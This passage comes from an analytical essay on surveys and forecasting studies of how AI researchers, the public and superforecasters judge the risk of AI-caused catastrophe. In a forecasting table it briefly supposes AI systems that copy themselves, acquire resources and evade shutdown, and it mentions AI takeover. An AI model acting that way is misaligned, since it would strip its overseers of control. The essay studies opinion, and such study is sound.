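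Field's recruitment makes selection effects hard to rule out. Most of his safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that he was on himself, and people who apply for such a fellowship are likely to be both worried about AI risk and well read on it. He also surveyed very few safety researchers. Every average he gives for them is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven answered those questions.

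The seven safety researchers could account for much of the correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated (0 means no connection and −1 a perfect inverse one). Suppose they averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and everyone else averaged about 1. The seven also disagreed much more strongly than the others with the claim that the risks are overstated, so the gap between the two groups would by itself produce a correlation of roughly −0.15 to −0.2. Among the other hundred or so people, familiarity might have almost nothing to do with concern. Field could check this by repeating the analysis without the safety researchers.

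AI Impacts' results also give some reason to doubt that ignorance explains scepticism, because the median answer from respondents who had thought little about the subject was the same as everybody else's.

An experiment could separate learning from selection, and Field included a small one. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages: one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a well-known warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a control, a magazine article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the differences between the passages were not statistically significant.

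Because Field assigned the passages at random, readers' earlier interest in AI safety can't explain any difference between the groups. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage. By a rough calculation, an experiment that small would probably have missed any effect below about three quarters of a point on the five-point scale. Safety researchers and academics differed by 1.7 points on whether the risks are overstated, so the experiment still counts against the idea that sceptics would agree with the safety researchers after hearing the argument once. It can't show whether months of study would change their minds.

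Field thinks the small shifts suggest that people hold robust worldviews and may become defensive. But a five-minute passage should also do little to change the minds of reasonable people who have already considered the question.

### Companies and universities

In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than those at universities to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Motivated reasoning could explain this, and so could selection, if more worried people avoided company jobs. Company researchers were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), which would be surprising if they simply believed their employers' advertising. No company researchers mentioned the environment, against 2% of university researchers. The two groups gave similar answers on whether AI companies should need explicit permission to train models on people's work.

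Researchers' expectations of AI made more difference than where they worked. Those who thought AGI inevitable were less likely than those who didn't to name hype as their greatest worry (2% against 10%) and more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Believing AGI is inevitable therefore seems to encourage both fear and enthusiasm.

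The surveys offer little evidence that company researchers as a group think catastrophe less likely than academics do. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median estimate was at least 5% among both industry and university researchers. In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but the sample seems to have included only 14 people from industry, too few for the difference to mean much.

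These surveys are most likely to miss the people who build the most advanced models. AI Impacts draws its names from conferences where frontier companies publish less and less, and it thinks their researchers are probably underrepresented. In September 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit, released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several spoke openly about extinction, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of it at 10% or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are overrepresented among them (SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*), so the interviews don't show what a typical engineer at a frontier company believes.

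### Are the people closest to AI less certain?

O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support Harry Collins's idea that "distance lends enchantment". They write, "There is more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology." Showing this would require comparing how uncertain each person was with how close they were to the technology, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

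The surveys found that researchers have many different worries, which isn't the same as being uncertain. A hundred researchers could each be sure of a different danger, and their answers would then be as varied as possible. They could also all put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, in which case they would agree completely while being very uncertain.

On the question about permission to train models, 5% of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public in an earlier survey. This is the closest the paper comes to measuring uncertainty, and the result is the opposite of what Collins's idea suggests, which is that the public should be surer than the researchers. But the question was about policy, and people can be unsure of a policy because they have never considered it, so the result is poor evidence against him too.

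Their measures of distance are no better. O'Donovan and colleagues know whether people work at a company or a university, and 75% of respondents said their job mostly involves AI. That could describe both an engineer who trains frontier models and a biologist who runs someone else's AI software all day. Donald MacKenzie would count the engineer as a maker and the biologist as a user, and his certainty trough predicts that the biologist will be more confident.

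AI Impacts asked each respondent to divide probability among several outcomes, so its survey gives better evidence of uncertainty than O'Donovan and colleagues do, although they complain that such surveys hide it. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but Grace and colleagues found that 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. About a third of all respondents were therefore hopeful but not confident that things would go well. This supports the claim that many researchers are uncertain, though it doesn't show that they are more uncertain than people further from the field.

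The safety researchers in Field's survey were an exception. Asked whether we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, they averaged 1.29, where 1 means strong disagreement, while academics and industry respondents averaged close to the middle of the scale. With only seven safety researchers, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that specialists in a danger can be surer about some of it than the wider profession is. It is hard to say what this means for MacKenzie's curve, because safety researchers could count as makers of safety methods or as critics who distrust the companies' assurances.

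None of the three surveys was designed to reach the executives, investors and business customers whom his curve would place in the trough. It is still unknown whether these groups are more certain than the researchers.

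## How do members of the public form their views on AI catastrophe?

Most people have never read a paper on AI safety or met anyone who trains frontier models, yet majorities in several countries see a real risk that AI could destroy humanity. In September 2026, the polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries for Politico. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55% and 65% of people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States saw at least a moderate risk of this. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of the same month, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

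These majorities may not be much more worried than AI researchers. Public First didn't define a "moderate" risk, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, as the median researcher did in 2023, could fairly call that moderate. But 17% of Americans chose "almost certainly", according to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, and only the most alarmed specialists are that confident.

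Public First began interviewing five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and one day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, so AI was getting heavy news coverage. The coverage can't explain most of the concern, because in a YouGov poll the previous December, 75% of Britons already said they worried AI could eventually threaten humanity.

### With and without a prompt

Asking people directly about extinction encourages them to agree that it's likely. In an older US poll, YouGov found that 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. People who wouldn't have brought up an alien invasion themselves may still call it somewhat likely when a pollster suggests it.

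"Concerned" is also ambiguous. People might say they are concerned because they think extinction is likely, or because it would be terrible even though they think it very unlikely. Small changes in wording may matter too. Only 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, even though "a technology" includes nuclear weapons as well as AI. Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to survival, which is a weaker claim and easier to accept.

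People seldom mention extinction when they choose the topic themselves. In May 2026 YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask Britons what impact AI would have on the UK over the next ten years. They talked about jobs, misinformation and fraud, and less often about healthcare, the armed forces, the arts and the environment. Extinction is not among the themes YouGov reports. However, the interviews followed a question about taxing work done by AI, which would have prompted people to think about jobs, and someone who expects a catastrophe in 30 years had no reason to mention it.

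Rankings avoid that problem and give a similar result. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 Seismic poll, in every demographic group. When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. So members of the public, much like researchers, commonly fear extinction from AI but usually worry more about its other risks.

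### The public and researchers compared

O'Donovan and colleagues compared the AI researchers in their survey with members of the UK public who had answered the same questions for the Office for National Statistics in 2023. Of the researchers, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Less than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Yet when both groups picked harms from a list, their top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

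If anything, the gap between 9% and 28% understates how much the researchers and the public differ. About 15% of the public gave no verdict on risks and benefits, compared with 4% of the researchers. Among people who gave one, 33% of the public and 9% of the researchers thought the risks were greater. The public's answers are also old, and Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* finds that UK adults increasingly believe the risks outweigh the benefits. The comparison is rough, however, because the researchers worked in 92 countries.

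Two other comparisons, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, suggest that researchers expect more good from AI than the public does, without necessarily expecting less harm. Bao and colleagues (2025) sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public into types. They found that 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public, and that 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that AI experts were far more optimistic than the public, but that both groups wanted more regulation.

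One explanation is that researchers know about uses of AI that most people haven't seen. Another is that people who expect no good from AI are unlikely to make a career of it. These surveys asked about AI in general, so they don't show which group thinks catastrophe is more likely.

### News and fiction

Critics of extinction warnings often complain that such warnings distract from harms AI is already causing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various dangers. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read,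 people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence that news coverage can change what people say about catastrophe. It also undermines the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers. But newspaper space and parliamentary time are limited, so extinction could still crowd out other subjects. The experiments also measured answers soon after people read a few headlines, whereas real coverage goes on for months.

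In a 1999 article, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how belief in a danger can spread through what they called an availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Each time someone mentions a danger, it comes to mind more easily for others, so they find it more plausible and mention it too. Concern for reputation strengthens the cascade, because once most people sound alarmed, anyone who doubts the danger may seem callous and keeps quiet. Activists and journalists who understand the process can start a cascade on purpose.

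One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In February 1989 a television programme reported that it could cause cancer in children. Parents threw apples away, schools stopped serving them, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar within months. Kuran and Sunstein thought the panic was far out of proportion to the evidence, but they also accepted that a cascade can draw attention to a real, neglected danger.

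The events of September 2026 look rather like an availability cascade. Millions of people saw Coxon's resignation post, other insiders joined in, pollsters asked the public about extinction, and journalists reported the results. If that coverage was the main cause of people's concern, the concern should have risen sharply and should fade when the coverage declines. The available polls don't show a general jump. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March, before the Hugging Face break-in and the resignations. But that question wasn't about extinction. A better test would be to ask the same extinction question every month and compare the answers with the amount of coverage.

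A cascade can also reassure people. If everyone a person knows laughs at talk of killer robots, she may find the idea easy to dismiss and keep any worries to herself.

There is less evidence about fiction, even though nearly everyone has seen a film in which machines turn on their makers. The closest parallel is Anthony Leiserowitz's 2004 study of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film about climate change. Americans who had seen the film were more worried about global warming than those who hadn't, though some may have gone because they were already worried. Only about a tenth of adults saw it, so national opinion hardly moved. Films about AI could work differently, since they have been around for decades and may have shaped how people imagine an AI catastrophe more than how likely they think one is. They could also make the danger look silly. One researcher in O'Donovan and colleagues'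 survey mentioned HAL 9000 and Skynet, two murderous computers from films, as examples of what did *not* worry them.

### Using AI, and liking it

People who use AI more tend to worry more about it. In YouGov's older poll, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Using the tools may have convinced people that AI is powerful, or people who follow the technology may both use it more and read more warnings. Working in the technology industry seems to make little difference. Among people who had ever worked in it, 43% told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

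The pattern could reverse even if nobody's views change. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or used it less because of the warnings. If worried people give up AI, the heavy users who remain will appear relaxed in a later survey, and researchers may wrongly conclude that experience with the technology reassured them.

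Answers about extinction may also partly reflect whether someone likes AI. According to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*, Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely than the other four nationalities in the Public First poll to see a risk of humanity being destroyed. They are also unusually positive about some ordinary uses of AI. YouGov found that Germans had by far the most favourable view of AI's effects on transport and crime, and that Spaniards were slightly positive about its effect on job security, while Britons were overwhelmingly negative. Within the United States, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

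Many people probably start from a general feeling that AI is bad and answer every question about it accordingly, including questions about job loss and loss of control. A system could easily cause one of these without the other, but someone who has thought about both might reasonably connect them, because AI that can do every job would also be more capable of taking over.

### Whom people trust

Few members of the public can check a claim about superintelligence, so it matters whom they believe. In a Quinnipiac poll, only 3% of Americans said they had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had not much or none. So there is little public support for the view, held by several executives, that developers can build a dangerous technology safely. In the CBS News poll, people wanted companies and the government to share responsibility for AI, and wanted the government to do more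 to restrict it than to promote it.

Distrust of a company should make people discount its warnings as well as its assurances. Clubic reports that 49% of French adults thought lab employees who warned of extinction sincerely believed in the danger, while 25% (34% of those aged 25 to 34) thought the warnings were marketing. Many people seem to reason that a lab employee's warning is more credible than a reassurance because it less obviously serves the employee's interest. The published figures don't show whether people who suspect marketing are also less worried about extinction, which would help show whether trust affects beliefs about the danger.

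### Is AI risk becoming a party issue?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, studied why Americans disagree so fiercely about climate change. His explanation is identity-protective cognition, in which people accept or reject factual claims to protect their place in a group. This can serve a person's interests well, because her own vote and car hardly affect the climate even if she is wrong about it, but she may lose her friends and neighbours if she disagrees with them.

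On this theory, better education won't settle the dispute, because clever people are better at defending what their group believes. In a 2012 study of about 1,500 Americans, Kahan and colleagues found that people with opposing outlooks disagreed more about climate change if they were good with numbers and knew a lot of science. Another explanation is that well-informed people know more about what their own side's experts have said. The theory also applies only once a belief has become a sign of group loyalty, which never happens with most scientific questions.

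AI risk could become a partisan issue, because an individual's opinion has almost no effect on whether AI causes a catastrophe and politicians have begun to take sides. On 14 September President Trump called the risk of extinction a hoax, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence the same month. But the sides are not divided neatly between left and right. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a forum in Washington where the main speakers were Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser on the far right. In Europe, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, supported the calls to slow down.

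Polls differ on how far American voters have divided over AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found no gap between the parties in June 2025. The Public First poll, covered in more detail in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), found a modest gap. The widest gaps are in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

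| Survey | Answer | Democrats, liberals or voters on the left | Republicans, conservatives or voters on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| Public First, September 2026 (Interfax) | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 61% |
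| Public First, September 2026 (The Blaze) | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |

The size of the gap depends on the question. Majorities on both sides see at least a moderate risk, and 17% on each side think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. The sides differ more on whether the risks are very serious. CBS News, which interviewed people in the same week, concluded that views did not closely follow party or age. In a US study by Clearer Thinking, politics had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI, and all the personal characteristics it tested together explained only 8% of the differences in concern.

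YouGov's comparison is the most worrying for anyone who hopes AI will stay out of party politics, because it tracks opinion over time. In three years, concern rose by 19 points among liberals but didn't rise among conservatives. Opinion on climate change divided in a similar way. In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two fifths of Republicans.

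The US parties are not yet very far apart on AI. Trump rejects a pause, but more of his 2024 voters favoured one (44%) than favoured continued development (40%). This is weak evidence that they ignore him, since Public First interviewed people from 13 to 15 September and many may have answered before hearing about his "hoax" post. Other countries have so far avoided a similar divide. In France, support for a pause ranged only from 48% among voters for the far-right Rassemblement national to 56% among voters for the left-wing Nouveau Front populaire.

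Even if the gap widens, identity may not be the cause. Liberals tend to be more willing to regulate companies, so the same news about careless developers might alarm them more. Kahan's theory more specifically predicts that well-informed Democrats and Republicans will disagree more about AI than poorly informed ones do. Pollsters could test this by adding a short quiz on AI to their surveys. They could also show some Republicans a warning from Bannon and others the same warning from Sanders.

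### Do people mean what they tell pollsters?

If 17% of Americans really think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, it is odd that so few of those tens of millions of people do anything about it. Transformer reported that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026.

Many members of the public who say they expect an AI catastrophe may not really believe it will happen. The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Dreaming of the End of the World* that people often treat a frightening story as make-believe, even when they say they believe it. One sign is that they rely on obviously weak evidence, such as being unable to see how people could have built the pyramids without aliens. Another is that their behaviour doesn't change. In May 2012, 8% of people in an international Ipsos poll said the world would end that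 December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar finished. Yet hardly any of them seem to have taken out large loans, even though they would not have expected to repay them.

Levy contrasts them with climate scientists, who test their evidence carefully and sometimes decide not to have children because of what they expect. He suspects that some people who talk about p(doom) are enjoying a story, but thinks it is probably too early to judge the experts who predict AI catastrophe.

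The first sign is hard to apply to the public, because pollsters rarely ask people why they gave an answer. Someone who is worried because Geoffrey Hinton is worried has much better evidence than someone who trusts the Mayan calendar, but may still have misjudged how many experts disagree with him.

If people don't change their behaviour, that is only weak evidence that they don't believe in the danger, because an individual can do very little about AI. Suppose a woman puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, and a letter to her representative has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it. The letter improves her own chance of survival by one in 5 billion, which is too little to justify writing it for her own sake. But it would also save 1.6 lives in expectation among the 8 billion people alive, so she should write it if she cares about everyone equally. People who do nothing may therefore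 sincerely believe in the danger but care much more about themselves and their families than about strangers, or they may never have done this calculation.

This defence doesn't fully answer Levy. People who believed in the Mayan prophecy couldn't stop the end of the world either, and his point was that they didn't prepare for it. But the prophecy gave a date, whereas Public First asked only whether AI would destroy humanity one day. A 35-year-old who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe before she retires still has a 90% chance of needing her pension, so it makes sense for her to keep saving. Saving would make little sense if she put that risk at 95%. Levy's argument is strongest against people who think catastrophe is both nearly certain and close, and it hardly applies to the much larger group who see a moderate risk.

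In the Opinium poll, about a third of people aged 18 to 34 said they had stopped using AI or used it less, which is some evidence that behaviour does change. But they were describing their own motives, and most of those who changed had only cut down. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), published two months earlier, 42% of people said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security. Some of the people Opinium polled may already have been limiting their use for another reason, then given a new one. Using a chatbot less also does almost nothing to prevent catastrophe, so it could be a sincere protest or just part of the story people tell about AI risk.

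A few people do act drastically. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk from AI. He had used the public forum of the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. If he did it, at least one person sincerely believed in the danger, but a single case doesn't show how many others take it seriously.

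Many survey answers are probably sincere but not firmly held. A person who has thought about the matter for a minute may pick "moderate risk" now and something else next month. The 7% of Americans who told Public First there was no risk at all may change their answers too. Their everyday behaviour is even harder to interpret, because someone who is sure that AI is harmless and someone who fears it but feels helpless will both go to work. Researchers would learn more from decisions that depend on what a person expects. They could ask people how likely they think catastrophe is within 20 years, and then track their pension savings and career choices.

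## Why do informed people still disagree after long discussion?

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, has twice tested whether people who disagree about AI risk move closer together after weeks of discussion with able opponents. Both times, the two sides finished almost as far apart as they began.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote about it with the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The experts included AI researchers, but also graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank staff who study threats to humanity in general. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes teams competing for money prizes. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion.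 The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the incentives favoured both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had something to gain by persuading one another.

Prizes for accuracy work badly for a question about 2100, because nobody can collect them. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that feedback on such questions comes slowly and that good short-run substitutes for it are hard to find.

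At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction due to AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, defined as at least a tenth of humanity dying within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes several readers and participants who blamed the tournament for the lasting disagreement. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments that AI could cause extinction, and that two months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted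 that after so long on LessWrong he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought AI was hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people for a follow-up meant to answer these complaints. The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) had all taken part in the tournament, put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% and given good reasons. The "concerned" group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. To find them, Rosenberg and colleagues started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study.

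The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be humanity's most important century, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair tried to summarise each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. All other discussion was on a private forum, where moderators stepped in when it turned combative.

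The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. This definition is narrower than the usual sense of AI catastrophe, because it excludes a world in which AI takes permanent control but leaves billions of people alive.

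| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Median chance that AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |

Even the small convergence had little to do with argument. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, which is hardly more optimistic. Among the sceptics, one corrected a typing error, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

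The two groups were also far apart on the chance of a disaster that left some survivors, though closer than they were on extinction (see the last row of the table). Their disagreement was therefore not only about how hard it would be to kill every last person, a difficulty sceptics often pointed out.

Rosenberg and colleagues see moderate evidence that poor engagement with each other's arguments does not explain why the groups still disagreed, which seems right. At the end, they asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each group summarised the other's views well. The concerned group knew that sceptics thought extinction required many things to go wrong in a short time and considered theory a poor substitute for real cases. The sceptics could explain why alignment might be hard and why competition might make companies careless. But one commenter on the Forecasting Research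 Institute's online summary noticed an important omission. The concerned group's own list began with the claim that *survival* requires many things to go right, and the sceptics left this out of their summary, although it is the reverse of their own main argument.

The study is less informative about whether expertise explains the disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were generalists and everyone in the concerned group was a specialist of some kind. Expertise and opinion matched almost perfectly, but this doesn't show that expertise makes people worry, because Rosenberg and colleagues had looked for specialists who were worried. The sceptics were also probably harder to persuade than most informed people, since they had already been through four months of discussion and kept their estimates below 1%.

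People are also stubborn in debates about subjects other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done joint research with their opponents. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and the rest said it was complicated. Few had abandoned their original theory.

### What would have changed their minds?

Perhaps the two groups expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case they could wait to see who was right. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but both think extinction is very likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They will mostly agree by 2030, because they will know whether that transformation has happened.

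To find out whether any real question worked like this, Rosenberg and colleagues and the participants collected about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was by 2030, and what they would think of the risk by 2100 if it happened. These are some of the medians:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
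|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Careful thinkers mostly agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
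| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The first row was the best crux for bringing the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake barely moves, so the gap *grows* to about 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael relaxes to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to 19.2. Combining the pair's own forecasts gives the finding a chance of about 22%, so the gap they should expect is

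0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

That is about one point, or 5%, less than before. (Rosenberg and colleagues report a drop of 1.2 points, slightly more than their figures for this pair imply.) All of the expected drop comes from the case in which nothing alarming turns up and Yael becomes less worried.

The 5% is low partly because of how probabilities work. Someone whose credence is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance that evidence will one day push it above 1%. And if Blake and Yael had agreed on how likely the finding was, the expected gap would not have shrunk at all, however shocking the finding, because each person's possible later credences must average to the present one. Nobody asked how several surprises together would affect the gap. The table gives stronger evidence that different expectations for the next few years explain little of the dispute. One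 group thought the dangerous abilities 25 times as likely as the other did, but if the concerned group turned out to be right about them, the median sceptic would still put the risk at only 1%.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would be greatly reassured if alignment researchers became less worried, but the median sceptic's view would not change at all. The sceptics paid most attention to other superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason for this pattern is sensible, since people whose judgement you trust have probably learned something if they change their minds. But if every superforecaster waits for the others to move, good evidence could take a long time to change their median forecast.

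### Is a worldview a cause?

The two groups' long-term forecasts were surprisingly similar. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. They differed most on timing. The median member of the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

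A good part of the dispute is about speed. That doesn't explain why the sceptics expected AI to match people at nearly every kind of mental work this century, but then to take several hundred years to overtake them in power. Some thought that robots would lag behind and that a long tail of tasks would still need people, but the institute lists the gap between the two milestones as an open question.

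Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the forecasts reflect deeper differences in worldview, meaning assumptions that people bring to many subjects, not only AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species, including many large mammals, when a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

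Explaining the disagreement by worldview comes close to restating it, since a person who assumes that the world changes slowly will think sudden extinction unlikely. If a worldview is the cause, it has to affect what people believe about other subjects too. One commenter on the institute's summary objected that unless the concerned group also trusts long arguments about other subjects, its trust in this one may be special pleading. Another suggested that believing in the danger could lead to a taste for theory, rather than the other way around, because anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory.

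A little evidence suggests a more general difference. In the tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to every kind of extinction, including by nuclear war and by disease, though the gap was much wider for AI. But people who choose to study a danger may have been more afraid of it from the start. A better test would be to measure how far people trust many-step arguments on an unrelated subject and see whether this predicts their view of AI. The institute has proposed similar research. Until someone does it, "worldview" is mostly a label for the disagreement that other explanations don't account for.

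### How the forecasts have turned out

Time has begun to test some of the tournament's predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

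| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four tests were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four outcomes followed from language models improving faster than expected, so they amount to a single test.

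The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought extinction was, so neither the superforecasters' record nor the experts' better forecasts about benchmarks is a reason to believe that group's estimate of the risk (0.38% and 3%, respectively).

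The results weaken the argument, made by several sceptics in the 2023 study, that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough. Each year of faster progress than they expected makes that view harder to maintain. Benchmark scores don't affect their other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone or the likelihood that people would respond in time.

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). By June 2026 the panel's superforecasters expected faster progress than its experts did. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours, while the median expert said 2030 and the public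 2037. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier date for human-level general AI. These are different people from those in the tournament, and the questions were about speed rather than danger. But if superforecasters still put the chance of extinction near 0.4% while expecting AI sooner than the experts do, then an expectation of slow progress was never the main reason for their low estimate.

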